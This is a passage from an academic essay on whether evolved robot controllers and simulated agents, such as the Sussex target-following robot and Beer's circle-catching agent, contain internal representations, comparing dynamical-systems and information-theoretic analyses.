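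One network in that paper, which controlled a simulated robot with only touch sensors, used noise more subtly. The output of one unit fluctuated between 0.55 and 0.79, and the right motor changed from half to full speed at 0.67. The robot therefore alternated at random between circling and going straight, which gave it a wide path well clear of the walls. The dynamics explain exactly what that unit does, though it is hard to see what its output level could represent.

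### The phase portrait belongs to another robot

A claim to predict everything a robot will do requires something like a phase portrait, which shows all the paths a system can take through its state space. A table of four rows is not enough. Harvey and colleagues did not print a phase portrait for the target follower. For the method, they cited *Circle in the round* (Husbands, Harvey and Cliff, 1995), where the robot is the simulated one.

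The robot had two light sensors and operated in a round room with a black wall and a white floor and ceiling. Its task was to reach the centre and stay there. Cliff and colleagues evolved eight separate populations of 60 controllers each for 100 generations. About half of the populations made little progress. The controller they called C2 was the best individual in the second most successful population.

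*For Whom the Bell Tolls?* (1994), by the philosopher Michael Wheeler, summarises the analysis of C2. The team first removed units that did nothing from the network and worked out which pathways from sensors to motors were active under which conditions. They then mapped the visual signals the robot would receive at different positions in the room. They combined the two into a phase portrait showing how the robot would tend to move from any position. Every starting point led to a single point attractor, which corresponded to a very tight circle around the centre of the room. The team therefore predicted that the robot would always succeed, and in their tests it did.

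They then lowered the wall from 15 units to 5, a height C2 had not evolved with. The network was the same but its visual signals were different, and the new portrait had two attractors. Both corresponded to successful behaviour, and tests again confirmed the prediction.

Wheeler notes that the details depended on the symmetries of this environment. In a round room with a uniform wall, what the robot sees depends only on its distance from the centre and its heading relative to it. The gantry room is rectangular, so describing the robot's position and heading takes three numbers, and describing a moving target takes at least two more. The lighting was also uneven, and single pixels fluctuated by up to 2 points out of 15 even when the robot stood still. A complete portrait of the target follower might be possible, but the complete prediction the team tested was for the other robot.

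### What a representational description of the follower needs

In the target follower, the brightness of patch 1 is the clearest candidate for a representation by Chemero's definition. A separate vision computer produces the signal, the motor units use it, and a high value sends the robot towards whatever white object is in the patch. Since selection favoured controllers that ended up near the target, a high value can reasonably be said to stand for "target ahead". An investigator could establish this by holding up a white card in various places and noting how the wheels turned, without knowing that the network contained any feedback loops.

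The three motor units are even easier to interpret. If they stand for the movements of the wheels, the team knew this before evolution began, because it had chosen which output units would drive which motors.

Patch 2 is harder to interpret. A fairly high value makes the robot circle, but that value doesn't correspond to any single object or direction. In the small-target task, the position of patch 2 let the controller use other visual features of the room to find the target quickly. Explaining what the signal is for requires seeing what the circling brings into patch 1 a moment later. That takes a record of how the robot and room affect each other over time, which is much less than a state-space analysis.

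The feedback analysis matters most for unit 5 and its loops, which is also where there is least to represent. Unit 5 carried no information about walls, although its label implies that it stood for contact with one. A few trials would show that the robot turns in the dark, but explaining why it keeps turning requires an analysis of the loops. Saying that the loops' activity stands for "no target yet" seems strained, because they run without any visual input and a bright patch 1 overrides them.

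None of these assignments requires a phase portrait, but the investigators did have to trace activity through the network. The robot therefore supports the dependency thesis if such a trace counts as a dynamical account. It is evidence against the priority claim, because the description of patch 1 is well supported even though nobody had a complete account of the robot in its room.

Another experiment on the gantry better supports the dynamical account. The team put up a paper rectangle and a triangle of the same width and height, and rewarded controllers for approaching the triangle and avoiding the rectangle. After about 15 generations, one controller did so from each of its starting positions. The robot drives straight only when patch 2 is bright and patch 1 is dark, and otherwise turns. The edge of the rectangle also produces this combination, so the combination does not simply stand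 for "triangle", and the robot often sets off towards that edge. As it gets closer, the rectangle brightens both patches and the robot turns away. The triangle also brightens patch 1 as the robot approaches, but because of the triangle's shape and the placing of the patches, a slight turn darkens patch 1 again and the robot continues towards the triangle.

The controller distinguishes the shapes by how the brightness changes as the robot approaches, and none of its momentary states is specific to either shape. An investigator who recorded the inputs at only one distance could easily get the representational content wrong. Harvey and colleagues got it right by following the robot's movement step by step, again without a phase portrait.

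### The view that there is nothing to describe

Wheeler doubts that the notion of representation is useful for understanding networks like these. He argues that representations, if they are real, must play a particular causal role, in which one subsystem sends information and another detects and uses it. Engineers build machines out of such subsystems because doing so makes a hard problem manageable. Evolution keeps whatever works, so an evolved controller need not be divided this way.

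Wheeler adds that a network in constant contact with a changing world will rarely settle into an attractor. Brian Yamauchi and Randall Beer evolved networks that produced the right sequence of outputs while still moving towards attractors that they did not necessarily reach. A state that the network hardly ever occupies cannot guide its behaviour. The states it passes through might correlate with things outside it, but correlation alone would not meet Wheeler's requirement. He thinks it is no longer useful to speak of senders and receivers if every part continuously affects the others. He does not rule out redefining "representation" to include such networks, but he sees little reason to do so.

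Dave Cliff, one of the robots' makers, went further in *Knowledge-based vision and simple visual machines* (1997), written with his Sussex colleague Jason Noble. Cliff and Noble argue that the evolved robots, including those on the gantry, use no representations. They say that a representation must be capable of being wrong, and that in these machines only an outside observer can be wrong about what a pattern of activity means. They also ask whether researchers already sceptical of representations had found none because they did not want to find any.

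Wheeler's argument fits the coupled loops that drive the target follower's turning very well, since they have no sender or receiver. But the signal from patch 1 runs one way, from the vision computer into the network, and the network can change it only by moving the robot. The signal has a source and a user whether or not the rest of the network divides neatly into parts. Wheeler could reply that the team built that channel and that his argument concerns what evolved behind it. But evolution determined where patch 1 lay and which units its signal reached, so the channel is partly evolved. The team also did not expect its controllers to lack all structure. Husbands, Harvey and colleagues (1997), in *Artificial Evolution*, predicted many interactions between the parts of a useful controller, but allowed that some parts might have a hierarchy of functions inside them.

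The team also tried the moving cylinder on other controllers that had evolved to find the small target, and some of them chased spots of reflected light on the walls. If their visual signals had the function of steering them to the paper target, those signals were in error. Cliff and Noble could answer that these controllers had evolved to rely on other bright features of the room, and were doing what selection had favoured. We can't tell which view is right from the scoring rule, because it rewarded a controller for getting near the target whatever it steered by.

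### The argument from complete prediction

The case for the redundancy claim is strongest for the robot in the round room. The phase portrait shows which way the robot will tend to move from any position, including untested ones. To predict how it will tend to move in another room, an investigator can keep the analysis of the network, replace the map of visual signals and draw a new portrait. A representational description would add something only if it predicted a movement that the portrait does not. There is no such movement, so Chemero treats the description as a gloss.

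The argument holds for prediction in a mapped room, but the map records which visual signals the robot receives at which positions, and someone trying to work out what the signals stand for would want this same information. A representational description adds nothing to the portrait partly because the analysis already contains the correlations that such a description would use.

A representational description takes much less work to apply in rooms that nobody has mapped. Someone told that the target follower "drives towards white things" would have expected it to pursue a white cylinder, without doing any calculation. The same description would have been a poor guide to the controllers that ended up chasing reflections. A portrait of each controller in that room might have distinguished the good trackers from the bad ones in advance, but would have taken a great deal of work.

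Cliff and Noble accept that talk of representation is redundant once the analysis is complete, but they think it is valuable earlier, as a place-holder for a causal mechanism that no one has yet uncovered. The priority claim does not allow for this earlier use. Chemero could reply that a place-holder is a guess, and that he is concerned with descriptions an investigator can justify. But if such guesses lead investigators to the mechanism, they have contributed something that the finished equations do not show.

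### Which account guides discovery

Chemero raises this difficulty against his own position with the example of Mach and atoms. Someone who thinks that a gas consists of particles, as Mach's opponent Ludwig Boltzmann did, has a reason to ask how large they are and how fast they move. Equations for the heat, pressure and volume of the gas give no reason to ask this.

Research on mental rotation gives a psychological parallel. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of line drawings and asked whether they showed the same solid object from two angles or two mirror-image objects. For pairs that showed the same object, the time people took to answer rose in a straight line with the angle between the two views. If people answer by turning an internal image at a steady speed, this is what one would expect, and the idea also gives an experimenter a reason to measure time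 against angle. A dynamicist could write an equation for the result afterwards, but it is less obvious what would have led a dynamicist to the experiment. (Psychologists still dispute what the result shows about internal images.)

The target follower fits this unflattering picture of dynamical work, since the team saw it track the cylinder before analysing how it did so. The robot in the round room does not fit, because the analysis predicted that it would succeed in a room with a lower wall and described the two patterns of movement that would produce that success.

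Dynamicists can also point to a model of human movement that Chemero cites, which Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz published in 1985. If you wag your two index fingers in alternation and gradually speed up, at some point they switch abruptly to moving in mirror image. Let φ be the difference in phase between the fingers, which is 0 when they mirror each other and π (half a cycle) when they alternate. In the model,

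dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

where a and b are positive numbers and b/a falls as the fingers speed up. Close to alternation, a small disturbance shrinks at the rate 4b − a. Alternation is therefore an attractor while 4b is greater than a, and it stops being one when b falls to a quarter of a.

The equation fits the switch that Kelso had already observed, but it also predicts two effects that he had not set out to explain. As 4b − a approaches zero, a nudged finger should take longer and longer to return to its rhythm, and the timing of the fingers should become more erratic just before the switch. Kelso and his colleagues looked for these effects because the equation predicted them, not because of any hypothesis about what the fingers or the brain represented, and they found both.

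Representational hypotheses can mislead investigators. Cliff and Noble imagine two wheeled robots, one that turns towards a lamp and speeds up, and one that turns away from it and slows to a halt. Each robot contains only two wires with amplifiers, each running from one light sensor to one motor. The wires cross in the first robot and run straight back in the second. Someone trained in conventional machine vision would probably guess that each robot measures the light on its left and right, compares the readings with stored values and issues commands to the motors, but opening the robots would immediately reveal the mistake. The Sussex team could similarly inspect every unit of their networks, whereas Shepard and Metzler had only their subjects' answers and response times.

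## Beer's object-catching agent

The Sussex team explained their target follower with a table of its responses and an account of its feedback loops. In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), Beer analysed a simulated agent more thoroughly, from its behaviour down to single connections between its neurons. The agent catches falling circles and avoids falling diamonds, and Beer found nothing in it that he was willing to call a representation of either. The cognitive scientist Marco Mirolli later looked for representations in agents with similar tasks, and found them in the agents for one task but not for another.

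### The agent and its score

The agent is a disc 30 units across that slides left and right while a single object falls towards it at 3 units of distance per unit of time. The object is either a circle 30 units across or a diamond with sides of 30 units, which is 42.4 units wide from corner to corner. Seven rays fan out from the agent over an angle of 30 degrees. When a ray meets the object, its sensory neuron receives an input that is larger the closer the object is along that ray. The seven sensory neurons feed five interneurons, which also feed one another and drive two motor neurons. The left half of the network mirrors the right.

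Every neuron follows the same kind of equation:

τᵢ dsᵢ/dt = −sᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(gⱼ(sⱼ + θⱼ)) + Iᵢ

Here sᵢ is the state of neuron i, and Iᵢ is its input from a ray, if it has one. The sum is the total input from the other neurons. The weight wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, θⱼ sets how easily neuron j responds, gⱼ sets how sharply it responds, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into an output between 0 and 1. The time constant τᵢ sets how slowly neuron i reacts. With a steady input and no other connections, a neuron covers about 63 per cent of the distance to its new level in one time constant, so its state lags a little behind its input.

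Two more equations complete the system. If x and y are the object's horizontal and vertical positions relative to the agent, and o₁₃ and o₁₄ are the outputs of the motor neurons, then

dx/dt = 5(o₁₃ − o₁₄)

dy/dt = −3

For example, if the motor outputs are 0.8 and 0.3, the object moves sideways across the agent's view at 2.5 units per unit of time.

Evolution set the connection strengths, biases, time constants and gain. The score was the average over 24 drops of

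p = 1 − |d| for a circle, and p = |d| for a diamond

where d is the horizontal distance between the centres of agent and object when the object comes level with the agent. (The scores come out as percentages, so d must run from 0 to 1 here.) The score depends only on where the agent ends up, and leaves open which feature of the objects it should use.

Beer ran 14 such experiments with small variations, and in seven of them the agents averaged above 90 per cent. The best agent, after 80 generations, scored 99.83 per cent on the 24 drops and 97.08 per cent on 10,000 drops from random positions. Some of its failures were unavoidable. When a diamond falls exactly over the centre of a perfectly symmetrical agent, nothing sends the agent left rather than right, so it stays put and catches the diamond.

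### What the agent responds to

The agent first moves underneath any object, then scans back and forth beneath it. Under a circle the scans shrink until the agent is centred. Under a diamond they end in a large movement away. Beer also held objects still at various heights, which never happened during evolution, and watched what the agent did:

| Height of the object | Circle | Diamond |
|---|---|---|
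| 200 and 175 | centres on it | centres on it |
| 150, 125 and 100 | scans it | scans it, at a higher frequency |
| 75 | centres on it | avoids it |
| 50 | avoids it | centres on it |

The last row shows that the agent's preferences are reversed at a height of 50, although it has normally committed to catching or avoiding the object by then. This reversal is a reason to doubt that any state of the agent simply means "circle".

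To find out which feature the agent used, Beer presented shapes with some of the diamond's corners and not others. A single corner on the left or right was enough to make the agent avoid the object, while the corner pointing down at the agent made very little difference. This suggested that the agent was responding to width. Beer then varied the widths of lines, wedges, ellipses and other shapes, and the agent switched from catching to avoiding at a width of about 33 for all of them. The exception to this pattern was at a width of about 40, nearly that of a full diamond, where the agent caught many of the objects again.

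Beer also swapped a circle for a diamond, or the reverse, at different moments during the fall. If the agent decided at a particular moment, later swaps should make no difference. Instead, the agent was largely committed to catching a circle during one scan, then uncommitted again during later scans except at the points where it reversed direction. Its decision became stable only when it had almost finished acting on it.

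These experiments showed, without examining the agent's internal workings, that it sorts objects mostly by width. An investigator who wanted to describe its representations would therefore know what to look for before analysing any equations.

### Two bundles of paths

The coupled system of agent and object has 16 variables, one for each neuron and two for the object's position. It has no fixed points because the object is always falling, whereas the Sussex robot had an attractor at the centre of its round room. Sixteen dimensions can't be plotted together, so Beer tried plotting three at a time. The clearest plot used the object's horizontal position, its height and the output of interneuron 9.

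In this picture, the paths of the 24 drops form two bundles, one for objects that start on the left and one for objects that start on the right. The bundles cross with each scan. For circles, they cross three times, then meet at the midline and stay there, which is a catch. As the object gets wider, the crossings happen earlier in the fall, and the bundles begin to separate after the last crossing rather than meet again, so the agent switches from catching to avoiding. At widths near 40, the bundles instead meet and merge at the third crossing, which explains the odd catches.

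If so, the bundles should merge at the second crossing for even wider diamonds, and at the first crossing for diamonds wider still. Beer therefore predicted two more ranges of width in which the agent would catch diamonds. He tested diamonds up to 100 units wide and found both ranges, one from about 47.7 to 54.5 and the other starting at around 59.

This is good evidence for part of Chemero's redundancy claim. Someone who described the agent as measuring width and avoiding wide objects would have wrongly expected it to avoid a diamond 50 units wide. The dynamical prediction is also a second reply, after the one from finger movements, to Chemero's worry that dynamical models only describe what experimenters have already seen.

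### How the agent's movement arises

The bundles show what happens but not why, so Beer analysed the agent separately from its surroundings. He imagined an object held at one position in the agent's view, so that the network's input was constant, and calculated the fixed points towards which the network would settle. Each fixed point gives the agent a steady sideways velocity. He repeated this for every position to map the regions where the agent would eventually centre the object, the regions where it would move away, and a central region where it would stop. The observer with the governor used the same method when she held the engine at one speed and waited for the arms to settle.

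In a real trial, the object keeps moving before the network can settle. The agent moves towards the object, overshoots because its neurons lag, enters the centring region on the other side and turns back, which produces the scans. When Beer reduced the lag by shortening the interneurons' time constants, discrimination got much worse. A circle's path eventually enters the central region slowly enough to stop there. The avoidance regions for a diamond are larger and reach higher, so they push its path away before it can stop in the centre.

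The top of the central region is at a height of m₆w/2, where w is the width of the diamond and m₆ is the slope of the sixth ray. If the rays are evenly spaced, the sixth leans 10 degrees from the vertical and m₆ is about 5.7. The region then begins at a height of about 85 for a diamond shrunk to a width of 30, and about 120 for one of normal width. The wider object reaches it about 12 units of time earlier, when the agent is at a different stage of its scan. Beer measured the original catches and found that their paths crossed the midline about 13.6 units below the top of the region. He used that number to calculate where each of the three ranges of mistaken catches should begin, and the results were fairly accurate.

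Finally, Beer traced the map to the neurons. The agent stops in the central region because inhibition of the interneurons outweighs excitation when the object covers the middle five rays or all seven. Interneuron 9 drives the scans from left to right. On the last scan before a catch, interneuron 12 becomes active and shuts interneuron 9 off early. Beer predicted that if he cut the connection from 12 to 9 just as a circle entered the central region, the agent would overshoot and avoid the circle, and it did. Interneuron 10 mattered less. Removing it lowered success with diamonds only from 99.38 to 99.18 per cent, and with circles from 95.08 to 88.77 per cent. Because Beer explains the behaviour by the roles of individual parts, his explanation looks much like a mechanistic one, and Zednik reads it as one.

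### Beer's case against representation

Beer looked for an internal state that represents some feature of the object to the rest of the network. He found no circle or corner detectors and no neural counterpart of a decision. The agent is sensitive to width, but he saw no evidence that any combination of interneurons represented it. The same interneurons are active several times as a single object falls, whether it is a circle or a diamond. In his view, the meaning of their activity lies in how it shapes the agent's movement and its response to later inputs.

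Beer considers the argument that an agent must have representations if its behaviour depends on more than its present stimulus, and answers that any internal state is enough to produce such behaviour. A network with a slow internal state can respond differently to the same input depending on what happened earlier, and few people would call every internal state a representation. He also argues that if cutting a connection causes a specific mistake, this shows only that the connection has a role in the dynamics, not that the agent has a representation. He sees the agent's mistakes as failures of timing between agent and object, not as false reports about the object.

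The verdict depends on a demanding notion of representation. By Chemero's more lenient definition, the seven sensory neurons probably count as representations, since each one's activity varies with the object's distance along a ray, and the interneurons use that activity to position the agent. Beer's argument about interventions is also stronger against some interventions than others. Cutting a connection shows that the connection matters. If copying a pattern that normally accompanies circles into the network made the agent catch a diamond, that would be better evidence that the pattern stands for something.

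Beer's dynamical analysis does make the conclusion that the agent has no width detector more convincing. A search that finds no detector might have missed one, but Beer could also explain how width affects the outcome without any neuron having to measure it, through the height at which the object reaches the central region and the stage of the scan at that moment. Someone who denies that an agent has a representation may need more dynamical analysis than someone who reports one and can point to it, because the denial requires showing what produces the behavior instead.

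This does not support the priority claim. Beer says that it is impossible to characterise the full 16-dimensional dynamics even of this agent, and that doing so is usually unnecessary because normal behaviour visits only a tiny part of the state space. If justified claims about representation required a complete dynamical account, Beer's own denial that the agent represents width would also be unjustified.

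### Fitzpatrick's agent

Beer first described the task in 1996 and asked whether his agents contained circle and diamond detectors. Fitzpatrick took up the question in *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, a paper for a course at MIT, before Beer had published his full analysis. Fitzpatrick used Beer's network architecture and task, and evolved a competent agent in several thousand generations with a population of 100. Networks of this kind with more than two neurons are hard to analyse mathematically, so he relied on experiments.

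Fitzpatrick too found that width was the cue. The agent treated a circle 42.4 units wide as a diamond, and a diamond 30 units wide as a circle. To see which sensors mattered, he first disabled them one at a time, but this also disturbed the agent's ability to approach objects. He then gave one sensor the signal for a diamond and the other six the signal for a circle, or the reverse. Only two sensors had much effect. When the object started on the right, they were the rightmost sensor and the one just left of centre. Their activity overlapped during the critical period for a diamond, while for a circle there was a gap between one stopping and the other starting. Fitzpatrick could produce anything from full attraction to full avoidance by changing the length of the gap. The agent performed almost as well when he reduced each sensor's signal to "on" or "off".

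Every interneuron's activity correlated with width, as expected in a fully connected network, so Beer slightly perturbed each interneuron at different times. Three were robust to this throughout. Perturbing either of the other two between about steps 50 and 100 could make the agent treat a diamond as a circle.

Fitzpatrick conceded that the states of these two neurons resemble a representation, since they correlate with the object and affect what the agent does. But he declined to call them one, for several reasons. The neurons' activity has a different interpretation, if any, before and after the critical moment. That moment varies with the object's distance, and the network uses the mirror-image neurons when the object starts on the left. He preferred to call the event a bifurcation, a point where a small difference sends the system down one of two very different paths.

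The short time that the two neurons hold information about width is a weak reason to deny that they represent it. A computer that holds a number in a memory location for a millisecond, then reuses the location, has still stored the number. A better reason is that every neuron correlates with width, so correlation cannot single out these two. The perturbations do single them out, but near a bifurcation even a small perturbation unrelated to width can change the outcome.

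He also mentions, in a footnote, another agent that he evolved on the task. In that one, a single neuron was high for diamonds and low for circles. The same task and architecture can therefore produce an agent with an obvious candidate for a representation and an agent with none. (Even for the obvious candidate, he thought one would still have to identify something in the agent that uses it.)

Without having analysed Beer's agent, Fitzpatrick guessed that it also relied on width, and Beer's later experiments showed that it did. The two agents differed in their timing. Fitzpatrick's responded to a change of shape only during a limited period, whereas Beer's changed its commitment until late in the fall. The description that carried over from one network to the other specifies what in the world the agent responds to. It is not yet representational, because it assigns no content to any internal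 state, but it allowed Fitzpatrick to predict a feature of Beer's agent without studying its dynamics.

### Could a dynamical analysis find a representation?

The journal *Adaptive Behavior* published Beer's paper with commentaries. In *Making Room for Representation*, Bullock (2003) asked what it means for a dynamical approach to be neutral about what goes on inside an agent. One possibility is that dynamical explanations have no place for representations, just as explanations in terms of colliding atoms have none. Beer's finding no representations would then be unsurprising, since the same method would find none in a traditional AI program full of symbols. Another possibility is that a dynamical analysis could reveal representations where they exist. In that case, Beer's result tells us something about his agent, but dynamicists still have to say what a representation would look like in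 their terms.

Bullock also questioned Beer's expectation that representations would correspond fairly directly to the objects and features in our own description of the task. An agent's representations might instead correspond to things that matter to its internal workings but that our description leaves out. Beer's analysis contains a possible example, the condition that the object covers the middle five rays. A narrow object meets this condition when it is near, and a wide one when it is farther away. The condition is neither a shape nor a width, but it directly affects whether the agent stops. Whether or not the resulting activity deserves to be called a representation, Beer identified the condition by analysing how the network responds to objects in different places. The dependency thesis is much more plausible for contents that an experimenter would not think of in advance than it is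 for width.

de Pinedo and Noble, in *Mind/body problems?*, agreed with Beer that the agent has no inner representations and wanted him to go further. (Noble had argued with Dave Cliff that the Sussex robots had none either.) They took Beer to think that, without representations, cognitive science must also give up talking about knowledge and meaning. They replied that this follows only if knowledge and meaning have to be inside the head. They regard them as features of the agent and its environment together, just as Beer regards perception and action. His paper already comes close to this. It denies that the network on its own "knows" the difference between circles and diamonds, and says that the distinction arises when the network has its body and is in its environment.

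De Pinedo and Noble also pointed out that Beer had to call his agent a circle catcher and diamond avoider. They argued that a reader given only the differential equations would find it extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to see what the complexity was for. This reverses part of the dependency thesis, because Beer's dynamical analysis relied on a prior description of the agent's task. His map divides the agent's view into regions of centring and avoidance because he already knew the agent had to do both. But they were defending a description of the whole agent, which leaves open whether any of its internal states represents anything.

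Beer replied to the commentators in the same issue with *Arches and Stones in Cognitive Architecture*. In his original paper, he already accepts the principle behind Bullock's second reading. He writes that if researchers can reliably identify internal configurations that re-present an agent's goals and environment, they should call them representations. He objects to stretching the word to cover any internal state that correlates with something.

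### Tasks that seem to need a stand-in

An obvious objection to Beer's task is that it is not "representation-hungry" in Clark and Toribio's sense, because the object is always in view. A representation-hungry task must have a target that is absent or hard to pick out from its signals. In one of their examples, quoted by Facchin, a macaque that has groomed a high-ranking female is likely to get her support in a fight, so other macaques do well to avoid fighting the groomer. They keep avoiding it long after the grooming has stopped, when they can no longer see any sign of the grooming, so it is natural to suppose that something inside them carries the information.

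For what that something would be, Clark and Toribio turned to the philosopher John Haugeland. On his account, a system represents if it meets three conditions:

1. It coordinates its behaviour with something that is not reliably present.
2. It does so by having something else "stand in" for the absent thing and guide behaviour in its place.
3. The stand-in belongs to a general scheme of representation.

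The last condition looks circular, as Facchin notes, since it uses the idea of representation to define representation. The second condition matters most for evolved agents. It is stricter than Chemero's definition, which does not require the target ever to be absent.

Beer admitted that the complaint about his task was partly right, but replied that his agent's behaviour is already partly disconnected from the object, because the same object has different effects depending on the network's internal state. This disconnection seems modest. The agent's lag lets the recent past affect its behaviour, but the object is still present to correct it.

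Facchin recently objected to the idea that representation-hungry tasks favour representations, because information about a target can be available even when the target is absent. He imagines Benedetta, who lands at Malpensa airport on her first visit to Milan and wants to see the cathedral, some 60 kilometres away. She cannot see it or remember the way, but she can follow signs, read metro maps, check her phone or ask people. Clark and Toribio's challenge assumes that when the target sends no usable signal, the surroundings do not supply the information either, and Facchin thinks this is generally false.

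An objector can answer that Benedetta must still interpret the signs, presumably with representations in her head. Facchin does not deny that she may have some; he argues only that the cathedral's absence does not show that she needs them. His argument suits people in cities better than simple agents in simulations, where the experimenter decides exactly what information the surroundings contain. If the object vanishes and leaves no trace outside the agent, an agent that still acts correctly must be relying on its own state or position. Position alone may be enough, since an agent that moved left when it saw a circle and right when it saw a diamond could "remember" which it had seen by where it was standing.

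### Mirolli's two tasks

Mirolli (2012), in *Representations in Dynamical Embodied Agents*, adopted Beer's own strategy of building agents that perform minimally cognitive tasks and then checking whether their internal states involve representations. He defined representing as standing in for something, and he gave embodied agents simple categorisation tasks.

Mirolli found no representations in the first task, but he also found that agents with no internal states could perform it very well. Such an agent's movement depends only on what its sensors receive at that instant, so it has nothing that could stand in for an absent object. Its success shows that the task does not require a stand-in, and Mirolli concluded that the lack of representations in this task has little bearing on the wider dispute.

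An agent can depend on its internal state in a task that other agents solve without any. Beer's agent, for example, got much worse at telling circles from diamonds when he made its interneurons faster.

Mirolli then made the task more representation-hungry with a simple change, and this time the agents' internal states qualified as representations by his criterion. He argued that the embodied and dynamical approach would benefit from accepting the notion of representation. His result also partly answers Bullock, since Beer's general strategy can lead an investigator to conclude that an agent has representations as well as that it lacks them.

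The implications for the dependency thesis are less clear. The two results show that the verdict varies with the task, but whether a state is "standing in" for something depends on what the state does, and several kinds of evidence could show that. Suppose an agent sees a circle or a diamond, the object disappears, and the agent must then move to one side or the other. Without finding any attractors, an investigator could test for a stand-in much as she could test the imagined wall-avoiding robot. She could copy the network's activity during the gap from a circle trial into a diamond trial, with the agent in the same position, and see whether it goes to the wrong side.

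A state-space analysis would explain how the activity lasts through the gap. The network might have two attractors under the same input, one for each kind of object, or it might drift slowly enough for the difference in activity to last. Beer's map of his agent includes places where the network has more than one stable state for the same object in the same position, and its history determines which one it settles into. It would be sensible to search for a stand-in there. But two stable states are not enough to establish a stand-in, because which one the network settles into might depend on the direction of the last scan rather than the kind of object.

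So an investigator does not need a state-space analysis to conclude that an agent meets Mirolli's criterion, although one could help. His finding would be a counterexample to the strongest version of the dependency thesis only if the evidence for the stand-ins holds up without such an analysis, and the contrast between the two tasks does not show whether it does.

An investigator may also need to understand the task first. The agents without internal states provide information about it that does not depend on the dynamics of any particular network. *May We Have Your Attention* reports that when Beer's group moved on to agents that had to attend to one object among several, it had to understand the structure of its tasks in detail before it could apply the three-level analysis to this harder behaviour. Beer and Paul Williams later added measures of information to the dynamical analysis of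 another evolved agent.

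## Evolved agents analysed with information theory

Experimenters can use information theory to measure how much a network's recorded internal states reveal about the world, without identifying any attractors. In 2015, Randall Beer and Paul Williams applied such measures to an evolved agent that they also analysed as a dynamical system, so that they could compare the results. Two years earlier, Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2013), in *The Evolution of Representation in Simple Cognitive Networks*, had turned one of these measures into a score for representation.

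### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty, in bits. If a quantity X has several possible values, and each value x has probability p(x), then

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

If a falling block is equally likely to be small or large, its size has an entropy of 1 bit, the uncertainty that one yes-or-no answer removes. If nine blocks in ten are large, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, because guessing "large" will usually be right.

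Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X : Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. Suppose that an agent has seen a block, that the block has since left its view, and that the agent has a memory unit which matches the block's size in 90 per cent of trials. Over many trials the combinations occur with these frequencies:

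| | Unit off | Unit on |
|---|---|---|
| Small block | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Large block | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Before looking at the unit, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the size. Afterwards, one size has a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The unit therefore carries about 0.53 bits of information about the size.

Conditional mutual information takes account of what the observer already knows from a third quantity:

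I(X : Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z)

If the third quantity is the agent's sensor, the unit still adds 0.53 bits while the sensor is blank, because a blank sensor gives no information about size. If the block comes back into view and the sensor shows its size, no uncertainty about size is left for the unit to reduce, so the conditional measure is zero even if the unit's state has not changed. If the sensor is blank for half of a recording and shows the size for the other half, the average is about 0.27 bits.

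An investigator can calculate these figures just by counting how often states occur together, but she needs enough trials. In four trials, two with small blocks and two with large ones, a unit that switches at random has a one-in-eight chance of appearing to carry a full bit about block size. Investigators can guard against this by shuffling the records and checking that the measured information disappears.

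### One agent and two analyses

In Beer and Williams's task, two objects fall one after the other. The agent should catch the second object, the probe, if it is smaller than the first, the cue, and otherwise avoid it. It should therefore catch a medium-sized probe after a large cue but avoid the same probe after a small one. Unlike the circle-and-diamond agent's, its response has to depend on an object that is no longer there.

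The agent could in principle store the cue's size in its own position. Beer reports in *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems* that some of the evolved strategies were strongly embodied and others largely disembodied. In the task as Beer and Williams analysed it in 2015, the agent watches the cue passively, so whatever it retains about the cue must be in the network.

The informational analysis measured the mutual information between each neuron's state and the size of the cue at successive moments. This showed how information about the cue rose and fell in each neuron, and which neurons still held it at the end of the cue stage. The same analysis was then applied to the probe stage, where what matters is which object is larger. It could trace information about the two sizes through the network to the point where it combined into a decision.

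The dynamical analysis traced the network's path through its state space on trials with different cues. Early in the probe's fall, all the paths head towards a single attractor. Later there is a bifurcation, a change in the number or type of attractors. There are now two attractors, and the paths divide into a bundle that ends in catching the probe and a bundle that ends in avoiding it.

### The quasistatic approximation

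The network's input keeps changing as the probe falls, so Beer and Williams used the quasistatic approximation to find its attractors, as Beer had with his earlier agent. They held the input fixed, worked out where the network would settle, and repeated this for the input at the next moment. The approximation treats slowly changing quantities as constant and builds up an account of the changing system from a series of snapshots.

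An invented neuron shows how this works. Its state s obeys

ds/dt = −s + 8σ(s) + I

where I is the input and σ is the same S-shaped function as in Beer's earlier agent. When I is 0, there is one attractor, at about 8. When I is −4, there are two, at about 3.8 and −3.8, with an unstable fixed point at zero between them.

Suppose one cue leaves the neuron at −1 and another leaves it at −6. When the probe appears, the input is 0 for one unit of time. The neuron's state rises towards 8 in both cases, reaching about 3.4 after the first cue and −2.0 after the second. The input then drops to −4, and the state settles at 3.8 in the first case but falls to −3.8 in the second. If the motors make the agent catch the probe when the neuron is positive and avoid it when the neuron is negative, the agent will catch the probe after the first cue and avoid the same probe after the second.

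The neuron never gets near the attractor at 8, but that attractor determines which way it moves before the input changes, so snapshots can be useful for a network that never settles. The approximation becomes less reliable when the input changes about as fast as the neurons do. An investigator who knew only the snapshot for an input of −4 would expect the neuron to end up at −3.8 after either cue, since both starting states are below zero.

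If both cues are equally likely and the recording is precise, the neuron's state carries one bit of information about the cue throughout. An informational analysis would locate that bit correctly, but it would not show that the drop in input was decisive.

### How the two analyses connect

In Beer and Williams's agent, one neuron carried the most information about relative size when the two bundles of paths were furthest apart. The dynamics make this easy to understand, because a neuron's state is a good guide to relative size when trials with larger and smaller probes have sent the network to clearly different parts of its state space.

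Even so, the informational description is more than a summary of the dynamical one. Mutual information depends on how states vary across trials, so a single trial has a path through state space but no mutual information. It also depends on how often each kind of trial occurs, which the agent's equations do not specify. If nine in ten blocks are large, the information carried by the memory unit falls from 0.53 bits to 0.21, even though the unit is still right 90 per cent of the time and nothing inside the agent has changed.

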